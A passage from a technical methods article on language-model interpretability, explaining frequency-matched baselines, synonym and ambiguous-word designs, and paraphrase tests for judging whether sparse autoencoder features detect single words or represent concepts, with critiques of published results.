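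| Surface-rule test | Does one rule of form explain the strongest passages? | 1,000 random features from one layer of Qwen3.5-9B | 17.2% pass as conceptual |

For example, a feature for 20 synonyms could have a concentration close to 1, because all 20 words fit among the top 30 tokens, but it would fail the single-token rule and might pass the surface-rule test.

### Why concentration cannot identify a concept

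A feature can have low concentration and still have a simple trigger. The feature for words beginning with "sta", mentioned earlier, spreads its activation over many tokens but follows a spelling rule. Another feature could fire on whatever word comes after "not", so its activation would be spread over hundreds of different tokens even though a single word causes all of it. Concentration measures which tokens a feature fires on, but the cause may be an earlier token.

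Ma and colleagues' results show that token concentration and response to inserted tokens can diverge widely. Average concentration was lowest at layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B on the mathematics problems, where the median feature had only 27% of its activation on its top 30 tokens. When the researchers inserted each feature's top tokens into ordinary text, 90 of the 100 features in that setting responded, compared with 64 in the setting with the highest average concentration.

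High concentration is equally inconclusive. Some concepts have few names, so a perfect feature for days of the week would activate mostly on a handful of tokens. A feature may also respond to one word in only one of its senses, such as "free" when it means "without charge". Finally, a feature that fires only on the full stop after angry sentences would have nearly all its activation on one token and still track anger.

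The scores are more useful for deciding what to test next. If most of a feature's activation falls on one keyword, the obvious test is whether the feature also fires when that word has a different meaning. If the activation is spread across many tokens, the words just before the feature fires may reveal a trigger that the token list misses.

### How word frequency shapes a group

A feature can enter a group only through words that occur in the text sample. A word that occurs *f* times per million tokens has an expected count of *fN*/1,000,000 in a sample of *N* tokens. For example, a word that occurs ten times per million tokens has an expected count of 0.3 in a sample of 30,000 tokens.

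| Occurrences per million tokens | Expected count in 30,000 tokens | Chance of at least one | Sample needed to expect 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3% | 30 million tokens |
| 10 | 0.3 | 26% | 3 million tokens |
| 100 | 3 | 95% | 300,000 tokens |
| 1,000 | 30 | almost 100% | 30,000 tokens |

The third column assumes that occurrences are independent. In real text, words cluster, since a document that mentions grief once is likely to mention it again, so the true chance of finding a rare word is lower than the column shows. Even with a list of 50 keywords, the few common ones determine which features qualify when the sample is small. This may partly explain why no feature qualified through 36 of Lan and colleagues' 49 emotion words.

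Common words are also more likely to bring features into the group by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 2,000 features whose five strongest tokens are effectively random draws from the text. If the keywords make up a share *F* of all tokens, the expected number of these features that qualify is 2,000 × [1 − (1 − *F*)⁵]. That is about 10 features when *F* is 0.1%, but only about 1 when *F* is 0.01%. A list with more words, or more common ones, would therefore produce a larger group even if the model represented no concept.

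A third effect is that the dictionary itself has more single-token features for some word frequencies than for others. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that 66.5% of the single-token features in GPT-2 Small's first layer belong to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency. Only 5.7% belong to the 1,000 most common tokens, and 27.8% to the rest of the vocabulary. The paper calls the middle range a "Goldilocks zone", but that range contains far more tokens than the top 1,000. Per 100 tokens, there are about 2.4 single-token features in the middle range, 1.9 among the most common tokens and 0.2 among the rarest. The clearest difference is therefore between rare words and all others. A list of moderately common emotion words will match many more single-token features than a list of rare ones.

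### Building a frequency-matched comparison group

A frequency-matched comparison group consists of features selected in the same way from unrelated words that are as common as the keywords. It shows what the procedure finds when the words share no concept.

1. Count each keyword in the text used for the selection, with the same treatment of capitals and leading spaces.
2. Sort the keywords into narrow frequency bins, for example 10 to 20 occurrences per million, then 20 to 40, and so on.
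3. List other words in each bin that have the same part of speech and the same number of tokens as the keywords. Remove any that are related to the concept.
4. Draw one replacement for each keyword, without using any word twice.
5. Run the whole selection again with the new list, including every filter and any matching across models.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, for instance 999, and compare the original group with the results.

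Word counts should come from the sample itself, because published frequency lists are based on other text. A word that is common in novels may be almost absent from mathematical reasoning. Matching the number of documents containing each word also helps, since 30 occurrences in one document offer much less variety than 30 in different documents.

Part of speech matters because SAE features carry a lot of grammatical information. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier identified the part of speech of English words from SAE features with 88% accuracy. If the keywords were mostly adjectives and the comparison words mostly nouns, a difference between the groups could be purely grammatical. Token count matters because a feature has to combine information from several tokens to detect a word that is split across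 them.

Researchers need to rerun the whole selection for every comparison group, because applying a punctuation filter or removing poorly matched pairs only in the keyword group may be enough to make that group look special. Inspection by hand is harder to repeat 999 times, so researchers can compare the groups before inspecting them, or have someone inspect a few comparison groups without knowing which list produced each one.

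The comparison can use any result reported for the original group, such as its size, its average token concentration or its similarity across models. If *b* of 999 comparison groups score at least as high as the keyword group, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/1,000, or 0.02 when *b* = 19. Similarity scores still need a separate shuffled baseline for each group.

If the comparison groups for Lan and colleagues' emotion features in Pythia also reached SVCCA scores around 0.83, that score would be normal for features tied to words of that frequency and would not be evidence about emotion. It would not show that the features are lexical either, because a model could represent emotions and unrelated words equally consistently.

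If the emotion group scored clearly higher, frequency would no longer be a good explanation, but a lexical explanation would still be possible. Emotion words appear in similar contexts, so their detectors may have similar directions even if each responds to only one word. To help test this, a second set of comparison lists can use related words on other topics, such as kitchen equipment, matched in the same way. If these groups score as high as the emotion group, the result comes from relatedness in general rather than anything specific to emotion.

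### Random labels for words

Another baseline tests whether a classifier has merely memorised which words belong to a category. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a category from a model's activations. The probe may reach high accuracy by learning the answer for each word separately, even if the model does not represent the category. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in which they gave each word type a random label and retrained the probe. Every occurrence of "of" might be labelled a verb, for instance, and every occurrence of "dog" a pronoun. Because these labels follow no pattern, a probe can learn them only by memorising words.

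Bondielli and colleagues applied this control to SAE features from Llama 3 8B. The probe reached 54% accuracy with random labels and 88% with the real parts of speech. A probe can get many labels right by memorising words, because a few common words make up a large share of any text. The researchers concluded from the 34-percentage-point gap that word identity plays a minor role.

That conclusion goes too far, because a probe trained on the model's embeddings, before any context enters, also reached 88%. Nouns tend to have similar embeddings, so a probe can learn a shared pattern for them, whereas random labels force it to learn each word separately. The gap therefore shows that the probe used patterns shared by many words, but not that the features respond to a word's role in a particular sentence.

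For a keyword group, researchers could mix the keywords with frequency-matched unrelated words and train a probe to tell the two sets apart using only the group's features. They would then shuffle the labels among the words and train it again. It is best to test the probe on words it was not trained on, since a probe that has memorised words will do no better than chance on new ones. Success with the real labels would show that the features respond similarly to different emotion words. A feature for a set of synonyms could also succeed, so the probe tests generalisation across words but not whether the features need emotion words at all.

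Bondielli and colleagues also replaced the selected features with random ones. Accuracy was 87% with 498 selected features and 24% with a completely random replacement. This test is easier to pass than one using random labels, because detectors for the right words would also beat random features.

### SAEs trained on random models

Heap et al. and Bricken et al. found single-token features in models with random or shuffled weights, which suggests a further baseline. Such features are possible because an untrained model still gives each token its own vector and carries that vector from layer to layer. The SAE can learn to detect it as a recurring pattern in the activations.

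Researchers can build the baseline by training an SAE with the same settings on a randomised copy of their model and running the same keyword selection. If the copy yields a group of similar size with similarly convincing labels, neither the size nor the labels are evidence that the trained model represents the concept.

The interpretation depends on which weights are randomised. Randomising all of them removes everything the model has learned about words, so "rage" and "fury" are no more alike than "rage" and "table". Keeping the trained embeddings, as Lan and colleagues did, preserves similarities between words but removes what the later layers have learned about context. A group that disappears when all the weights are randomised but survives when the embeddings are kept probably depends on similarities between word vectors. A group that disappears in both cases depends on more of the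 trained model, although the later layers could still just be helping it detect words better.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared trained and random versions of GPT-2 by checking whether features recurred across SAEs trained with different seeds. The trained model had many stable features, while the random model had very few. Automatic explanation scores again did not distinguish the two models.

The lack of stable features is surprising if random models mainly produce clean detectors for single tokens, because the token vectors are the same for every SAE seed. The dictionary had 16,384 entries, while GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so each SAE may have covered a different selection of tokens or combined them differently. Stability helps to distinguish features of a trained model from those of a random one, but it cannot distinguish concepts from words, because the stable features in the trained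 GPT-2 included detectors for single words.

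## Testing synonyms and words with two meanings

Random models and matched word lists can't separate a word from its meaning, because the two usually occur together in ordinary text. Synonyms can separate them, because they express the same meaning with different words. So can ambiguous words such as "bank", which can change meaning while keeping the same form.

### Four kinds of sentence pair

Researchers can combine synonyms and words with two meanings in a two-by-two design. They pair sentences that use the same word or different words, with the same meaning or different meanings.

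| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "She borrowed money from the bank" and "He paid the cheque into the bank" | "She borrowed money from the bank" and "They fished from the bank" |
| Different word | "They fished from the bank" and "They fished from the shore" | "She borrowed money from the bank" and "He sharpened the pencil" |

They compare the model's activations at the target words in each pair, such as "bank" and "shore". Pairs that share both word and meaning set the ceiling for similarity, and pairs that share neither set the floor. When a pair uses "bank" in two different senses, any similarity above the floor comes from the word alone, and when it uses "bank" and "shore" with the same meaning, that similarity comes from the meaning alone.

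Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used this design to find out why single neurons in language models often respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts than neurons, so each neuron must help represent several. But a neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers may be responding only to the word.

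The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of American texts from the 1960s in which annotators labeled each word with its sense in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa chose nouns and verbs with two very different senses, and left out 31 common verbs such as "have" and "get", whose listed senses differ mainly in grammar. They also removed duplicate and very short sentences. This left 407 words with 5 to 15 sentences for each sense. Only 251 of these words had a synonym that occurred in enough SemCor sentences, so the synonym condition has about 12,500 pairs, while each of the other conditions has about 40,700.

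Ait Hou and Hwa took the activations from the MLP in each layer, the part that processes each token separately. If the model split the target word into several tokens, they used the activations for the last one. They measured similarity mainly as the cosine between two activation vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

### The lexical contribution ratio

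The lexical contribution ratio compares the effect of sharing a word with the effect of sharing a meaning:

$$R_{\mathrm{lex}} = \frac{S_{\mathrm{word}} - S_{\mathrm{meaning}}}{S_{\mathrm{both}} - S_{\mathrm{neither}}}$$

Each *S* is the average similarity within one of four groups of pairs, which share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. Suppose a shared word adds *w* to the similarity of pairs that share neither, and a shared meaning adds *m*, whether or not the other is present. The ratio *R* is then (*w* − *m*)/(*w* + *m*). It is 1 if only the word matters, 0 if both matter equally and −1 if only the meaning matters. The word accounts for (1 + *R*)/2 of the difference in similarity between pairs that share both and pairs that share neither.

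For LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model in the study, the average similarity over all layers was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. With a ratio of 0.45, the full range is (0.117 − 0.076)/0.45, or about 0.09, of which the word contributes about 0.066 and the meaning about 0.025. On these figures, two uses of a word in the same sense have a similarity of only about 0.14, so most of the activation at a word depends on something other than the word or its sense.

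This split is approximate because it assumes that the two effects add up. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the interaction was below 0.04 in every model and call it small. But an interaction close to that limit would be almost half of LLaMA-2-70B's range.

In all nine models, which range from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, similarity was highest for pairs that shared both word and meaning, followed by pairs that shared only the word, then only the meaning, then neither. The ratio stayed above zero at every layer. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%.

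Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the comparison on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns and again found more overlap for a shared word than for a shared meaning. GPT-2's ratios were 0.98 in the first layer and 0.57 in the last, both about 0.25 higher than on SemCor. They describe the two sets of results as a close match, but only the direction of the effect is the same, not its size.

### Does the model just inherit the effect?

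Both senses of "bank" start from the same embedding, so some overlap between them is inevitable. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore also calculated the ratio for the embeddings. They reasoned that a higher ratio in the MLP would show that the effect is not simply inherited from the embeddings, and they report finding a higher ratio. They give the embedding ratios as 0.71 to 0.88, but the highest value in their table is 0.89.

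| Model | Embeddings | First MLP layer | Lowest MLP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The numbers don't support that conclusion. In the six left-to-right models with an embedding baseline, the MLP ratio exceeds the baseline in the first layer, usually by 0.03 or less. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, the ratio drops below the baseline in the second layer and stays below it. In the bidirectional models, BERT and ELECTRA, it never exceeds the baseline. This is the pattern to expect if the word signal enters with the embedding and later layers gradually add context to it.

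The baseline is also hard to compare with the MLP. At the embedding stage, a word has the same vector in both of its senses, so the similarity between them is always 1. The ratio is then (1 − *S*_meaning)/(1 − *S*_neither), which is below 1 only because synonyms have more similar embeddings than unrelated words. A layer that made all different tokens less similar to each other could raise the ratio slightly without strengthening the response to word form.

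The main result still holds, because the overlap from a shared word is real whether or not the model inherits it, and a feature that detects an inherited word signal is still lexical. But the fall in the ratio suggests that early layers have more word detectors, so researchers should compare keyword groups at several depths before drawing conclusions about the model.

### The sense selectivity index

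The ratio describes whole layers. To classify single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa used the sense selectivity index (SSI), which is Cohen's *d* between a neuron's activations for the two senses of a word:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma_{\mathrm{pooled}}}$$

Here *μ*_A and *μ*_B are the neuron's average activations for the two senses, and *σ* is the pooled standard deviation. A neuron that averages 6.0 for the financial "bank" and 5.8 for the river "bank", with a standard deviation of 1.0, has an SSI of 0.2. If the averages were 6.0 and 1.0, the SSI would be 5.

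Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if its SSI is above 2, and sense-blind if its SSI is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. They describe these cut-offs as standard conventions for large and small effects. But the usual convention is 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one, so a "sense-blind" neuron can have a nearly medium-sized preference.

Small samples make the labels even less reliable. With ten sentences per sense, about the average in this dataset, a neuron with a true SSI of 0.8 would score below 0.5 about a quarter of the time. With five sentences per sense, about 1% of neurons with no preference would score above 2. Both estimates assume normally distributed activations. Fewer than 1% of neurons in the 12-layer models qualified as sense-selective, so some of them could be chance results.

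To check the classification, Ait Hou and Hwa searched without sense labels for neurons that respond consistently to one word and more strongly to it than to other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these word detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. The second figure is low partly because of the search method. A neuron that fires strongly for one sense and not at all for the other responds inconsistently across the word's sentences, so the search would tend to miss it.

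Neurons that seem insensitive to a word's meaning individually can still carry information about it together. Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to tell apart the senses of the 20 Wikipedia nouns. Classifiers using sense-blind neurons in GPT-2 reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for those using the most selective quarter of neurons. Always guessing a word's more common sense would account for some of that accuracy. Still, a low SSI for every feature in a group doesn't prove that the group carries no information about meaning.

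### Do SAEs separate the senses?

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested SAEs. They counted a feature as active for a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense, and as sense-blind if it fired for both senses with a Cohen's *d* below 0.5 between them. Across the layers they tested in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18% to 36% of active features were sense-blind.

A larger dictionary hardly helped. Ait Hou and Hwa compared GPT-2 SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, and the larger one had a slightly higher share of sense-blind features in four of the five layers. In the ninth layer, for example, the share rose from 17.7% to 22.4%.

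This seems to contradict *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), which found that larger dictionaries separated senses better. The paper tested SAEs on 1,112 pairs of sentences, half using the target word in the same sense and half in different senses. An SAE gets a pair right if its strongest feature at the target word is the same in both sentences when the senses match, and different when they don't. Accuracy rose with dictionary size but levelled off at about 64 times the width of GPT-2's activation vector, or roughly 49,000 features. The smaller dictionary in Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison was already about 43 times that width, so most of the improvement may come at smaller sizes than they tested.

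The two measures also count different things. A larger dictionary may add a strong feature for the river "bank" while keeping the feature for the word. This would change the strongest feature and improve Minegishi and colleagues' score, but barely affect the share of sense-blind features. Looking only at the strongest feature can also mislead, because that feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. Minegishi and colleagues point out that an SAE with random activations gets a nearly perfect score for separating different senses. The test is therefore informative only together with the pairs in which the sense stays the same.

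Ait Hou and Hwa's most striking example is feature 5132 in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary. Its automatic label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it fires about equally for both senses of 232 of the 407 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". The label is clearly wrong. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word form, but this doesn't follow, because the feature fires on 47.5% of all inputs and its activation doesn't distinguish between the 232 words. It is neither lexical nor conceptual in the sense used here.

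The 18% to 36% figure has the same problem. A feature for nouns, or for a particular position in the sentence, would also fire equally for both senses of "bank" and count as sense-blind. To show that a feature detects a word, researchers must show that it also fires more on that word than on others. Ait Hou and Hwa did this for neurons but not in their count of SAE features, so the count is best read as how many features fail to separate senses, for whatever reason.

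### A small word-identity subspace

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for the directions that carry word identity. For each of 62 words, they subtracted a synonym's average activation from the word's average activation. This should cancel the shared meaning and leave the difference in form. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, and removed the top directions from the activations.

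| | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: ratio | Pythia-1B: gap | Pythia-1B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 20 directions removed | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 directions removed | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

The gap is the similarity for a shared word minus the similarity for a shared meaning. Removing twenty directions, less than 1% of the dimensions in either model, reduced the gap by 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the gap fell by 37% to 51%, but those figures are the reductions in the ratio.

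They also report that removing the directions makes a word's two senses slightly more alike and synonyms less alike. Those changes would widen the gap rather than close it, so the gaps in the table fit only if the signs are reversed. In GPT-2, removing 20 directions would then lower the similarity between senses by 0.019 and raise it between synonyms by 0.054. So the procedure mostly makes synonyms more alike and does much less to separate a word's senses.

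Part of the effect follows from how Ait Hou and Hwa found the directions. The differences between 62 words and their synonyms can span at most 62 directions, so removing 50 of them leaves these words few ways to differ from their synonyms on average. Repeating the measurement on words not used to find the directions would show whether the subspace carries word identity in general.

### Imperfect synonyms

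Few synonyms have exactly the same meaning, and many also differ in grammar or tone. Any difference in meaning lowers the similarity between synonyms and makes the word look more important than it is. Ait Hou and Hwa address this with a second ratio that needs no synonyms, (*S*_word − *S*_neither)/(*S*_both − *S*_neither). If the effects are additive, this ratio is the word's share of the range. They find that it changes with depth much as the first ratio does.

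They also checked whether the 251 words with synonyms were typical of all 407. They compared how much similarity falls when a word changes its sense, and found no significant difference between words with and without synonyms. But the word itself stays the same in this comparison, so it measures the effect of meaning and can't show that the effect of word form is typical too.

A better set of synonyms would fit the particular sentence. In *Conceptizer* (2026), a language model receives a sentence with a marked word and a list of candidates, and keeps only those that could replace the word without changing the meaning. Each replacement must be a single word with the same part of speech and grammatical form. If a word has no real synonym, the model may return an empty list instead of a poor match. Replacing a word within one sentence also has an advantage over pairing sentences from a corpus,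 because the surrounding words stay the same.

### When the context comes too late

Most current language models read from left to right, so the activation at a word can't reflect anything that comes after it. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, give the example of "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The activation at "bank" must be identical in both sentences, because they are the same up to that word. A finance feature tested at "bank" would therefore wrongly appear insensitive to meaning.

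Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, avoided this by using only sentences in which the clue comes before the ambiguous word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". This left 504 of their 672 sentence pairs. They then tested how well the distance between the word's activations in the two sentences predicted human ratings of how related its meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, 52% for one with 410 million and 60% for one with 6.9 billion. Very small models are therefore a poor guide to how well larger ones separate senses.

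If the clue to a word's meaning has to come after the word, researchers can also read the activation at the end of the sentence. *RSD* (2026) compares activations at the word and at the end of the sentence for a few words in GPT-2. The activation at the word separated the senses of "make", "break" and "give" well. The senses of "drive" and "stay" were easier to separate at the end of the sentence, although there were few examples. The senses of "play" were hard to separate at either position.

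Clues that appear after a word could have reduced the separation between its senses in Ait Hou and Hwa's left-to-right models. They found no significant correlation between the ratio and a word's position, but position is only a rough guide to whether the clue has already appeared. The BERT results are more reassuring because BERT processes the whole sentence at once, and a shared word still produced more overlap than a shared meaning at every layer.

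### Newer models

The nine models date from 2018 to 2023, so newer ones could rely less on word form. Scott and colleagues included the newer Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen, the median cosine distance between two uses of an ambiguous word rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. Next-token predictions still differed most in the late layers. A distinction can therefore affect a model's predictions even when cosine similarity barely shows it, and measuring cosine distance only in late layers may underestimate how well the model separates senses.

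Scott and colleagues didn't test synonyms, so their results don't give a lexical contribution ratio. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) provides evidence that meaning matters more in a newer model, Gemma-3-27B. When English sentences were reworded, the sets of active SAE features had an average overlap of 0.63, where 1 would mean identical sets. But the paper compares activations at the ends of whole sentences, not at a word and its synonym.

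### Applying the design to a keyword group

Testing a keyword group requires synonyms that were not used to select its features. Otherwise, a collection of word detectors could pass the test because each synonym has its own detector. In Lan and colleagues' emotion list, for example, "glee" can't serve as a test word for "joy" because both are keywords. A suitable synonym should also be absent from the top tokens of every selected feature, share no stem with a keyword, and be about as common as the word it replaces.

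Adding words from neighbouring topics helps. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a test of several features, each with ten words chosen to fit its description. The test could not distinguish the five coffee-related features, because each also responded to the other features' words. For an emotion group, "clever" or "cold" could show whether a feature that fires on synonyms also fires on words for personality or physical sensation.

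A keyword needs to be split by sense if one of its common meanings falls outside the concept. In the emotion list, "free", "kind" and "pain" are the obvious cases. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the senses before measuring anything, so that nobody can choose the division that gives the cleanest result. For "pain", this means deciding in advance whether physical pain counts as an emotion.

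Using fifty sentences per sense instead of ten would reduce the standard error of Cohen's *d* from 0.45 to about 0.2 for a feature with no preference for either sense. The clue to the meaning should come before the keyword. This can be checked by showing someone the text up to and including the keyword and asking which sense it has.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the terms "detection" and "separation", which fit the two requirements for a conceptual feature. A feature fails at detection if it doesn't fire on synonyms, and at separation if it fires on the wrong sense of a keyword. The table shows how often five invented features fire at the target word when the keyword is "kind" and the concept is kindness.

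| "Kind" meaning gentle | "Kind" meaning type | "Considerate" | Unrelated words | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 2% | 1% | Detects the word |
| 95% | 5% | 2% | 1% | Detects one sense of the word |
| 95% | 93% | 85% | 1% | Detects a set of words in any sense |
| 92% | 6% | 80% | 1% | Passes both tests |
| 50% | 48% | 49% | 47% | Fires too often to identify a word or a concept |

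A feature fails the synonym test if it fires on the held-out synonyms no more often than on unrelated words of similar frequency. It fails the sense test if it fires about as often on the wrong sense of its keyword as on the right one, and the sample is large enough to rule out a substantial difference. A partial result, such as firing on half of the synonyms, is best reported as a rate.

Some keywords, such as "joy", have no common meaning outside the concept. The sense test can't be applied to features that were included in the group only because of such words, so these features should count as untested, not as passes. If most of the features in a group fire on their own keywords but fail the synonym test, the group is a collection of word detectors, and its name describes the keyword list better than it describes the features.

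## Testing paraphrases

A feature that fires on unseen synonyms could still be responding to a list of words, just a longer one than the list used to select it. This explanation is less likely if the feature still fires after whole passages are reworded, because the vocabulary, word order and grammar all change while the meaning stays the same. Paraphrase retention is the share of a feature's activating passages that still activate it after rewording.

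### Running the test

1. Collect passages that activate the feature, from text that played no part in selecting it. Include moderate activations as well as the strongest ones.
2. Reword each passage at least twice without using any of the group's keywords, their other forms, or the top tokens of the selected features.
3. Ask people who do not know the results whether each rewording keeps the meaning, and drop those that fail.
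4. Record how often the feature fires on the remaining rewordings.
5. Record how often it fires on mismatched paraphrases, which are rewordings of other passages, and on ordinary unrelated text of similar length.

The retention gap compares the results of steps 4 and 5:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_i(x'_j), \qquad M_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_i(y'_j), \qquad G_i = R_i - M_i$$

Here *x*′ⱼ is a rewording of a passage that activates feature *i*, *y*′ⱼ is a mismatched paraphrase, and *A*ᵢ is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. If a feature fires on 52 of 80 rewordings and 12 of 80 mismatched paraphrases, its retention is 0.65, its mismatch rate is 0.15 and its gap is 0.50. A feature that fires on almost everything, such as the climate-change feature above, would have high retention but a gap close to zero.

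If the 80 rewordings come from 40 passages, it is safer to use 40 as the sample size, because two versions of one passage tend to succeed or fail together. The margin of error on the retention of 0.65 is then about ±0.15.

The mismatched paraphrases should come from passages that do not express the concept. If every source passage is about anger, a perfect anger feature will fire on all the mismatched paraphrases too, and its gap will be zero. Comparing the mismatched paraphrases with ordinary text shows whether the paraphraser's style affects the result. A feature that fires on 15% of mismatched paraphrases but only 3% of ordinary text is probably responding to that style.

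Researchers also have to decide where in the passage to measure the feature's activation, since the paraphrase no longer contains the keyword. Taking the highest activation at any token favors longer passages, because the feature has more chances to fire. Measuring only at the last token can miss a feature that fired earlier. Researchers need to use the same rule for the mismatched paraphrases.

### Keeping the keyword or removing it

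A paraphrase can test different things depending on whether it keeps the keyword. Take the sentence "She was furious that the train had left without her." The paraphrase "The train had gone without her, and she was furious" keeps the keyword, so it tests whether the feature is robust to a change of context. The paraphrase "It made her blood boil that the train had gone without her" removes the keyword, so it tests the lexical reading. A detector for the word "furious" would pass the first test and fail the second.

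Rewording can stop a feature from activating even if the keyword stays, so it helps to test paraphrases that keep the keyword as well as paraphrases that remove it. The difference between the two retention rates estimates how much the keyword itself matters. The table shows four invented features.

| Keyword kept | Keyword removed | Mismatched | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6% | 3% | Depends on the keyword |
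| 93% | 85% | 4% | Does not need the keyword |
| 55% | 50% | 4% | Unstable, but not because of the keyword |
| 96% | 95% | 94% | Fires on almost anything |

The main published tests were not designed to remove each feature's keyword. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts from a feature's activating examples and told it to preserve anything the examples had in common. If every example contained "watermelon", so did the new texts. Karne told the paraphraser to keep names, numbers and technical terms. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, asked for different words, but one of their printed paraphrases still contains "Hillary Clinton", "voters" and "rally" from the original. High retention in these studies is therefore weak evidence against a lexical reading.

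### What the published tests found

Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts, similar to ones that activate the feature, that also activate it. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini used 15 short activating excerpts to generate ten similar texts. Most features had high sensitivity in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million entries. But among 1,347 features with high automatic interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

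Poor writing by the language model does not seem to explain the failures. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the target feature "indistinguishable" from the activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These averages cover only features that still fired on at least 90% of their excerpts after the researchers cut each excerpt to about 20 tokens. This filter removed 51% of features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest, and it favours word detectors, which need little context. Since the new texts also kept the shared words, a reliable word detector could score close to 1.

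Huang and colleagues tested real paraphrases on GPT-2. GPT-4o wrote two paraphrases of each passage, and people checked whether they kept its meaning. The study used TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. Averaged over three dictionary sizes, retention for rare features fell from 0.645 with *k* = 32 to 0.591 with *k* = 64 and 0.497 with *k* = 128. Quadrupling the dictionary size at fixed *k* made almost no difference.

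This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose slightly with the number of active features. However, the studies used different models, SAEs and kinds of text, and covered different features. Huang and colleagues call a feature rare if its activation frequency is between 0.5% and 5%, and they excluded anything rarer, which was about 74% of the features that ever fired. That cutoff would also exclude most detectors for single emotion words, since even a word that occurs 1,000 times per million tokens makes up only 0.1% of the text. A keyword group may therefore behave quite differently from the features they studied.

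The mismatch rates in Huang and colleagues' tests are also surprisingly high. In one comparison, rare features fired on 69.0% of true paraphrases and 45.2% of mismatched ones, a gap of 0.238. One likely reason is that they averaged activation vectors over a whole passage before encoding them, whereas the SAE had mainly learned from single tokens. They then changed the training to keep features that were active on the original ranked above their competitors on the paraphrase. Retention rose to 75.5%, which would look like a clear improvement on its own, but the mismatch rate also rose, to 50.7%, so the gap hardly changed.

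Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, found a similar gap by comparing whole sets of active features in Gemma models. For 30 sentences in English and Serbian, the average overlap was about 0.54 between a sentence and its paraphrase and 0.28 between unrelated sentences. If two sets are the same size, an overlap of *J* means they share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their features, which is about 70% for paraphrases and 44% for unrelated sentences.

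Features that represent content can do better. In Karne's later study, features with content labels missed 14.8% of English paraphrases at layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B and 7.3% at layer 53. But Karne selected only features that fired on both the English original and a Russian translation of the paraphrase. Features chosen without that requirement would probably miss more.

A feature's failure to activate on a paraphrase is evidence against the feature, but the model can still represent the concept. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed one token per text, searching for changes that disturb the SAE's output. The active features changed substantially, yet simple classifiers trained on the model's activations still detected properties such as positive sentiment, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage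 points. An ordinary synonym swap reduced the overlap between active features by about 30% but did not switch off any of the strong features they followed.

### Competition and thresholds

In a TopK SAE, a feature can stop firing even if its own score hardly changes, because other features can overtake it. Its margin is

$$m_i = a_i - c_i$$

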